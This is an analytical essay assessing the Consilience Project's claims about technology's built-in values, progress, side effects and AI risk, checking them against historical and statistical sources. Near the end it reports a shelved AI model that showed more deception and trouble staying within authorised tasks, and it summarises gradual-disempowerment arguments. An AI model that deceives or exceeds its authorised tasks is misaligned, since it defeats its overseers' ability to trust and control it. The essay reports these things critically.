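The team traces its longest chain of consequences from the plow. In its account, the plow produced food surpluses, which led to fortified towns. Plowing took upper-body strength, so it favoured men and changed ideas about the worth of the sexes. Farmers who beat an ox all day could no longer worship it, so religion moved from animal spirits to a single god or gods above nature. The resulting belief in human dominion prepared the way for the industrial revolution.

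There is good evidence for one link in this chain. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested an idea the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. They matched present-day populations to records of how their ancestors had farmed. Where ancestors used the plow, fewer women now work outside the home, own firms or sit in parliament, and people hold less equal views about men and women. Unequal societies might have been quicker to adopt the plow, so the economists also compared places by whether the soil and climate favoured wheat and barley, which benefit much more from plowing, or sorghum and millet. The pattern held. It also appeared among the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws as their neighbours but inherited different beliefs. The plow seems to have changed values, and those values outlasted its use by generations. This is a stronger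 result than the Consilience Project claims for its own example.

The rest of the chain is speculation, and some historical facts count against parts of it. Ancient Egyptians plowed with cattle and worshipped the Apis bull. Jericho had a stone wall thousands of years before anyone hitched an animal to a plow, and the Inca built fortresses and vast storehouses without draught animals. The team presents these links as confidently as the one about gender, so a reader cannot tell which links anyone has tested.

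### The case for neutrality

Few philosophers defend neutrality outright. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) states the strong form of the thesis, that technological artifacts cannot embody moral values. Joseph Pitt defended it in 2014, arguing that if artifacts contained moral values, people could identify those values by examining the artifacts, which they cannot do. Measuring a knife's blade and testing its steel, for example, reveals no value that favors murder or cooking. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. By this definition, the values belong to the people who make and use knives, because a knife cannot endorse anything.

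The philosopher Boaz Miller objects that this definition settles the question in advance. Heyndels agrees, and adds that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, not the act of endorsing it. He also rejects the view that an artifact is only a lump of matter. Calling something a knife already mentions what it is for, and investigators can establish an object's function from evidence, as archaeologists do with unfamiliar tools. If the function is to harm or exclude people, as with spikes that keep homeless people off a bench, the moral value is as open to investigation as the function. The dispute continues, and Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess a further exchange between Pitt and the philosopher David Morrow.

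Heyndels's argument is the more convincing one, but it does not establish the project's broader claim. The strong thesis is that artifacts can never embody values, so a single counterexample refutes it, and a critic can accept that many other artifacts are neutral. The project's team holds that all technologies carry values from the start, and the example of benches with spikes does not show that this is true of paper clips.

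The most famous counterexample is also in doubt. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges replied that the rules already banned buses from the parkways, that designers elsewhere also built low parkway bridges, and that other roads led to the beach. The same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses that went there. Heyndels notes that an invented bridge would refute the strong thesis as well as a real one, since the thesis is about what is possible, but the project's claim is about history and so needs real cases.

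Joerges's point about the bus ban makes the bridges seem irrelevant to the exclusion, but it can also support Winner's argument. A legislature can repeal a ban much faster than anyone can raise two hundred bridges. Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, quotes an aide who gave this as the reason for building them low. Whether or not the aide remembered correctly, an object can keep a policy in force after the policy's supporters have gone, which is a good reason to pay attention to the values of the object's builders.

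### Built-in values and side effects

Pitt could accept nearly everything the project reports about smartphones and scales. He agrees that people build things with ends in mind, and his position allows for tools that change their users. This raises the question of whether "values are built in" means anything more than that technologies have side effects. Feenberg explains in *Critical Theory of Technology* that the answer matters because, if technology is neutral, its disturbing effects on society are accidents of progress, and people can only argue about whether the benefits outweigh them.

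The philosopher Philip Brey's definition of built-in values makes the claim testable. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018), a master's dissertation, quotes him as describing them as "built-in tendencies to promote or demote the realization of particular values". Unlike a mere side effect, a tendency should show up across many kinds of users and weaken when designers change the feature responsible. Turn-by-turn directions plausibly have such a tendency, because they remove the need to remember a route, while a paper map does not. The feed experiments in the previous section tested for such tendencies and found real but small ones.

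In the early 1980s Rutt worked at The Source, an online service that charged by the minute and did well by giving people what they wanted quickly. If advertising later reversed that incentive, much of the harm comes from how companies earn money, and a ban on online advertising, which Rutt favours, would do more than a new theory of design. Stein replied that TikTok would be as addictive without advertisements, because its feed learns each user's preferences and serves up more of the same. He also expected a subscription company to want customers to need its product. Both explanations can be partly right, but to the extent that Rutt is right, the values are in the business model and not in the technology.

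The team's practical case may not depend on its claim that technology is never neutral about values. A company that learns its product harms teenagers ought to change it, whether or not a philosopher would say the harm is in the product itself. Even if technology is neutral and only people are responsible for harm, the company is not excused, because its designers are people.

The team's claim about power also fits badly with the rest of the essay. The team calls values intrinsic to all technology but denies that any technology is intrinsically centralising or decentralising. Its evidence is the internet, which China has managed to centralise. Winner took the opposite view of some technologies, arguing that an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command because it is so dangerous. If design can incline people towards isolation or an obsession with weight, it is hard to see why it could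 never incline them towards hierarchy. The team itself observes that cloud computing tends to favour those who are already powerful. It could remove the contradiction by treating a technology's values and its effects on power as tendencies that people can resist with effort. Chinese censorship takes constant effort, which suggests that the internet does tend towards decentralisation.

### Whose values, and by what method

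Suppose a designer accepts all five propositions and has to decide whether a messaging app should encrypt messages so that not even the company can read them. Encryption protects dissidents and battered spouses, but also people who trade images of child abuse. The team wants technology to respect limits "such as sanity, dignity, and justice", but both sides of this dispute appeal to dignity and justice. The team says that axiological design must work out constructive ways to engage with disagreement without falling back on relativism. That describes the task accurately, but the essay doesn't explain how to do it.

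Stein told The Jim Rutt Show that the team was trying to start a conversation and did not claim to have founded a field. He wants product teams, engineers and founders to talk to social philosophers. That list leaves out users, as well as people who never use the product but have to live with it. He said regulation might help in places, but he did not recommend a government panel to approve new technology. He suggested instead that companies pool staff and money to think through design decisions together, though he admitted that he did not know how to bring this about. An agreement among technology companies about which values to design for would also look a lot like the private power over public life that the project warned against in 2021.

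The Amish come closer to practising axiological design than any company does. Many of their communities allow a telephone in a shared shed but not in the house, because they worry about what it would do to family life and visiting. Their population still doubles about every twenty years. But the Amish share a religion, and members who disagree can leave, whereas companies that make a phone for a billion people have no community with shared values to consult.

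The computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value sensitive design for that situation in the 1990s, and the Consilience Project cites it among earlier approaches. According to Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD*, designers identify both direct stakeholders, who use a product, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. They distinguish their own values from the stakeholders' values and from those the technology explicitly supports. They then move back and forth between conceptual work on which values are at stake, empirical work on what people experience, and technical work on what different designs would do. Their tools include scenarios that follow a product's effects over time, tokens for mapping stakeholders, and a deck of prompts called the Envisioning Cards. People have used the cards to explore how mobile phones could keep homeless young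 people safe and to help design national health systems in East Africa.

Designers applying the method to a bathroom scale would count children who watch a parent weigh in every morning as indirect stakeholders. They would balance the wish for health against the risk of obsession, ask families how the number affects them, and test alternatives, such as a scale that shows only whether weight is rising or falling over several weeks. The project's essay does not give designers this much guidance.

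The method does not settle deep disagreements either. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* argues that its grounds for treating values such as autonomy, privacy and equality as universal are contentious. But the method requires designers to find out who disagrees and about what, which is a large improvement on letting founders and philosophers decide.

The project mainly adds scale, asking designers to assess whole sets of technologies together. The maker of an app, for example, would consider everything else the phone does and the fact that its owner sleeps beside it. The project also stresses forced adoption, which interviews with a product's users can miss. Neither idea is wholly new, since value sensitive design already treats tools and infrastructure as interdependent, but the team gives them more weight. Both ideas also make the work harder. Rutt pointed out that The Source could barely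 stay in business and had nobody to spare for studying third-order effects.

Stein proposes anticipating the obvious effects of a product and monitoring the rest after release, as agencies monitor pollution. He accepts that nobody who built the first cars could have predicted the motorway system, but he thinks a company that deliberately designs for compulsive use can predict that people will use its product compulsively. This proposal is the most practical part of his case, but pollution monitoring works because agencies have agreed on what to measure and how much is too much, and the team proposes no equivalent for effects on minds. Releasing a product in stages would at least provide a comparison group. Economists used Facebook's staged release in this way to measure its effect on students years later.

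Rutt recalled that when he designed an email system in his twenties, he left out a feature of the older system that told senders when someone had opened their message, because he thought it was none of their business. The decision took him perhaps 20 minutes. Marketers later found ways to track opened messages.

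## Progress, side effects and artificial intelligence

One designer's restraint, like Rutt's over his email system, does not bind anyone else. "Development in Progress", which The Consilience Project published on 16 July 2024, examines the same problem at the scale of a civilisation. It criticises the progress narrative, the belief that innovation, markets and science improve human life in general. The team objects that people who hold this belief count a technology's intended benefits and overlook harms that appear later or somewhere else.

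### A test for progress

The Consilience Project proposes that a change is progress only if its makers "systematically identify and internalize its externalities as far as reasonably possible". Internalising an externality means preventing or paying for a harm that others would otherwise have borne. A factory does this when it filters its smoke, but not when it builds a taller chimney, which only sends the smoke further away.

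Because the test judges a procedure rather than results, an innovator could pass it and still do harm, or fail it and do good. Surgeons first used ether publicly in 1846, and colleagues across Europe adopted it within months without studying its wider effects. Ether therefore fails the test, yet the team lists surgery under anaesthetic among the benefits that hardly anyone would give up. Elsewhere in the essay, the team sets a standard based on results, under which an innovation should be neutral or better for everything it affects. Almost nothing meets that standard if it is read literally. The phrase "as far as reasonably possible" makes the procedural test usable, but people who disagree about a technology will also disagree about what is reasonable.

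### Fertiliser and its consequences

The main example is the Haber-Bosch process. Fritz Haber worked out how to fix nitrogen from the air in 1909, and Carl Bosch demonstrated it on an industrial scale in 1913. The process combines nitrogen with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia, the basis of synthetic fertiliser. The team accepts that the process largely freed humanity from famine and that almost two-fifths of people alive today would not exist without it.

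It then lists more than 30 side effects. Some follow closely from the use of fertiliser. Rain washes nitrogen into rivers and coastal waters, where it makes algae multiply, and the resulting loss of oxygen creates dead zones for marine life. The supply chains for synthetic nitrogen also produce about 2% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Other effects are much less direct. More food allowed the population to grow, which increased demand for cheap beef, and ranchers cleared parts of the Amazon to supply it, which may disturb rainfall far away.

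The team says that the causal connections vary, but it doesn't estimate how large each harm is or how much of it fertiliser caused, so a farmer or minister could not use the list to decide where to cut fertiliser first. The Amazon example also assigns responsibility too broadly. If an invention is responsible for whatever the people it feeds go on to consume, then vaccines are also responsible for deforestation, because the people they save consume things too.

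As an alternative, the team recommends regenerative agriculture, which rebuilds soil through cover crops, crop rotation, composting and more natural grazing. The team expects better soil to produce more nutritious food, cleaner water and healthier people, but it gives no figures for yields, which matter most if two-fifths of humanity depends on the present system. In April 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertiliser. Rice production fell by about a fifth within six months, and the government dropped most of the ban that November. The sudden ban shows how dangerous a badly planned transition would be, though it was a poor test of methods that need years to work.

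### Lead and poverty, checked

The essay opens with Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who found in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The team reports that in 2019 lead exposure killed 5.5 million people through heart disease and took 785 million IQ points from children under five. The notes cite a modelling study by Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), *Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults*, which gives the same figure for deaths but 765 million IQ points. More importantly, the essay omits the uncertainty in the death toll. The study's range is 2.3 million to 8.3 million, and its central estimate is about six times the earlier one from the Global Burden of Disease project. The team also calls lead the leading cause of cardiovascular death, although the Global Burden of Disease project attributes far more deaths to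 high blood pressure.

These figures cover lead from every source, including paint, cookware, spices and battery recycling. By 2019 only Algeria still sold leaded petrol for cars. Midgley's additive therefore accounts for only part of the toll, though its share over the whole century was enormous.

The team treats leaded petrol as a case of naivety, in which people were unaware of the wider effects. The history suggests a worse failure, in which society had a warning and an alternative but no authority was willing to act on them. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson publicly warned against leaded petrol in 1925, but a government committee let sales go ahead the next year. Midgley knew that ethanol also reduced knocking.

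Governments did act half a century later. In its notes, the team cites Egan and colleagues (2021), who found that average blood lead in young American children fell by about 95% between the late 1970s and 2011–2016. The essay mentions the bans but not this result, which is good evidence that regulation can undo much of such a harm.

The team writes that it is "not clear at all" that the global poverty rate is falling, and that poverty measured at $6.85 a day has hardly fallen in thirty years. The nearest source in the notes is a Twitter post by Jostein Hauge, who argues that the usual poverty line is far too low. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report 2024*, about 3.5 billion people live below $6.85 a day, roughly as many as in 1990. But the world's population has grown by almost three billion since then, so the share below that line has fallen from about 70%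 to 44%.

Extreme poverty has fallen much further. In 2025 the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. By the new line, the number of extremely poor people has dropped from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to around 800 million. The team objects that roughly as many people were extremely poor in 1800. The objection is weak because, as the team's own notes explain, nearly all of the world's 0.9 billion people were extremely poor then, compared with about one person in ten now.

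The team argues more convincingly that $2.15 was a very low threshold and that income measures miss food people grew or gathered for themselves. The second point weakens comparisons with 1800 much more than comparisons with 1990. Progress has also slowed badly since the pandemic, but "not clear at all" is wrong for the past three decades.

The team makes an even weaker claim about war, that the total destructive energy available for it is trillions of times greater than ever before. The supporting note compares individual weapons, from a musket to the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

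### Four ways to prevent harm

The last part of the essay offers four methods. One of them, prudent problem-solving, is a sequence of questions to ask before inventing anything. In the case of Midgley's engine, an engineer would first state the need, a smooth and efficient engine, and then ask whether knocking was a real problem or a discomfort people could accept. If it was real, the engineer would try to remove its cause. If that failed, the engineer would look for places where the problem does not arise, and then for an existing substance with known risks. That search would have led to ethanol. The engineer would invent something new only after all these steps.

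A new invention would then go through yellow teaming, in which a team assumes that a plan works and asks what else it will do. A red team, by contrast, attacks a plan to find out how it might fail. The yellow team asks what someone must extract to make the product, who gains power from it and how rivals will respond. It tells designers to assume that users will eventually do everything the product makes possible. For example, Twitter's founders built a site for short posts, and propagandists used it to run networks of fake accounts.

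The team believes that yellow teaming could have produced "a totally different kind of social media". The essay's notes include a reason to doubt this. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can hardly predict a technology's effects until it is widespread, and by then can hardly change the technology. Yellow teaming is meant to avoid this problem through careful thought in advance, but the essay gives no example of a company changing a product because of it.

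The third method is precautionary regulation of the most dangerous technologies, which the team says include AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Developers would have to show that a system is safe before release, as aircraft makers do. This rule suits cases like leaded petrol, where critics had to prove harm while the product was already on sale. However, the team also argues that ordinary citizens have almost no influence on American policy and that companies capture their regulators through lobbying, donations and job offers. If that is right, AI companies would help write the rules meant to restrain them. The team also wants to take money out of politics, but the captured legislature would have to pass that reform.

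Synergistic design means finding one change that meets several needs. For example, a tree in a well-planned garden gives fruit, shade and shelter from wind, and feeds pollinators. The team's examples are regenerative agriculture and the redesigned social media feeds discussed earlier, which had modest results. The idea is sensible as an aim, but it doesn't help when needs conflict, as they do when cheaper food means more fertiliser in the rivers.

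### Superintelligence as a cure for everything

"Development in Progress" treats techno-optimism as the current form of the progress narrative. It says techno-optimists expect geoengineering to fix the climate, gene editing and nanotechnology to cure disease, and superintelligence to fix humanity's failure to coordinate. Accelerationists add that people have a duty to reach that future as fast as possible. The Consilience Project replies that neither group explains how to stop new solutions from causing worse problems.

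This reply holds even if AI is powerful. Alice Hamilton was already telling General Motors in 1925 that lead was poisonous, so the same warning from an AI system would have given the company no new information. Better answers may change little when somebody profits from the harm, but they can change a great deal if they make the harmless option cheaper. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and people who don't care about the climate now buy them.

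The complaint is a fair criticism of Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which the team cites. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and proposes more technology as the solution to technology's problems. But he also argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths from illnesses it could have helped to cure. The team doesn't estimate those deaths, so it leaves out a side effect of its own proposal. It also concedes that managing technological risk will probably require advanced technology, which supports part of the accelerationists' case.

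The current text of the Consilience Project's 2022 essay on technology and values is more balanced. It suggests that generative AI could fill the world with deepfakes and destroy shared knowledge, or could give each person a summary of the world's information fitted to their needs. The term "generative AI" was uncommon before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months after the essay, so the team may have added that sentence later. According to the essay, the outcome depends on law and culture, but above all on design.

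### How AI could do harm without going rogue

Much writing on AI risk concerns systems that escape human control. In May 2023 Daniel Schmachtenberger made a different argument on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens, who teaches about energy and the economy. The argument is Schmachtenberger's personal view, though it overlaps with the unsigned essays.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Wisdom is the ability to choose goals that remain good when one considers everyone and everything they affect.
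2. Most goals are narrow. A company or agency has a few measures of success and a limited group to serve, so harm to anyone else does not show up in its results.
3. Competition favours narrow goals. Groups that hold back lose markets or wars to groups that do not.
4. Efficiency does not solve this. When a machine uses less energy, energy becomes cheaper to use, new activities become profitable, and total consumption can rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.
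5. AI makes people better at pursuing almost any goal. Companies raced to release language models, users adopted them extremely quickly, and other businesses built on them, which made them hard to withdraw.
6. AI therefore speeds up extraction, pollution and arms races even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. Research that applies AI to genomics in order to cure cancer, for instance, might also make biological weapons easier to build.

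Schmachtenberger does not want people to abandon technology. He calls himself a pessimist about it under the present incentives and an optimist about what people could build under different ones.

The fourth step needs more support. Hagens said that energy efficiency had improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use had grown by 63%, but population and incomes also grew in those years. Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence on such rebounds in energy use and found that they may cancel more than half of the expected savings, but the paradox in its full form requires them to cancel all of the savings.

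The sixth step is the weakest. If AI helps with almost any goal, it also helps people who design batteries, vaccines and pollution sensors. Schmachtenberger says that new technology under present incentives speeds up catastrophe more often than not, but he offers no count of cases to support this. The first three steps do support the more modest conclusion that making AI obey its owners would leave many of its dangers in place.

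Some AI safety researchers have reached a similar conclusion from a more specific argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, institutions could drift away from human interests without any AI system seizing power. A falling share of income going to wages would be one sign of this. Schmachtenberger's argument is much broader but offers fewer signs that can be measured.

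### Can anyone afford restraint?

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. The Consilience Project concedes that such a trap threatens its proposal, because firms that spend money on preventing side effects lose out to firms that do not. Schmachtenberger said on The Great Simplification that a company that paid the full environmental cost of its materials would price itself out of the market, so "either everybody has to or nobody can".

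His example of an escape is the Sabbath. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead, and others have to follow until nobody has time for their children. A strict rule that binds everyone removes the advantage, so people can rest without falling behind.

A modern case is the refrigerants known as CFCs, which Midgley also developed and which turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase them out and to restrict trade in them with countries that didn't join, so staying out became costly. Every country eventually joined. The main replacements were strong greenhouse gases, as the team's theory would predict, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well. But CFCs warm the planet even more strongly, so the replacements did less harm than the chemicals they replaced.

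AI is a harder case than CFCs, because a handful of companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that holds back has nothing comparable to sell. In a note on arms races, The Consilience Project argues that only parties able to win a race can stop it, and that they call an agreement impossible to excuse themselves. The first point is helpful because it limits how many parties have to agree. The team exaggerates when it adds that nobody reserves even a tiny fraction of military spending for diplomacy or power-sharing. From 1991 the Pentagon paid to dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which deactivated more than 7,600 warheads.

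A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 bears on whether AI companies can hold back. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. So a leading company gave up a release in the middle of a race. OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so the delay was short. The Wall Street Journal reported that the shelved model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. These faults could also have hurt OpenAI's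 customers, so the company had a commercial reason to fix them that it would not have for, say, damage to public knowledge.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to a Sabbath. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December report by Reuters, says that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, so none of these rivals gains by skipping the expense. However, the commitments are voluntary and do not bind Chinese developers. The steps with deadlines so far concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, not limits on what a company may release. The two events show that competition leaves room for some restraint,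 but not that a company would accept a lasting disadvantage to protect outsiders.

### One failure or many?

If the team is right, AI risk is one symptom of a wider failure, and treating it separately will achieve less than people hope. Even if engineers made every AI system follow its owner's instructions perfectly, armies would still race to automate weapons and companies would still compete for attention. The pattern does not depend on AI, since an industry also profited from leaded petrol while it harmed other people's children. The view also gives specialists a reason to check whether a fix in their field moves the danger into another.

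Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale, by how neglected they are and by how much extra effort would help. Toby Ord does this in *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from unaligned AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. The numbers are guesses, but critics can dispute them one at a time, and donors can use them to help decide what to fund next. The theory of the metacrisis has no such ranking. It implies that screening orders for synthetic DNA and funding a cultural renewal both matter, but it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

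Ord's book also shows a way to combine the two approaches. He distinguishes risks from risk factors, which are conditions, such as war between great powers, that make several risks worse. Competition that puts those who show restraint at a disadvantage fits the second category well. NonZeroSumJames's account of the metacrisis as a coordination problem could also help combine the approaches, because it names one mechanism that researchers could look for in each case and find to be strong, weak or absent.

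The broader theory is difficult to test because almost any result can fit it. Any harm a technology does counts as evidence of the metacrisis, while any good it does may be narrow or may come before a later harm. The team could make the theory easier to test by predicting, before a particular fix goes ahead, which new harm will follow and whether it will exceed the old one. The replacement of CFCs would have been a fair test, and a prediction that the replacements would do more harm than CFCs would have failed.
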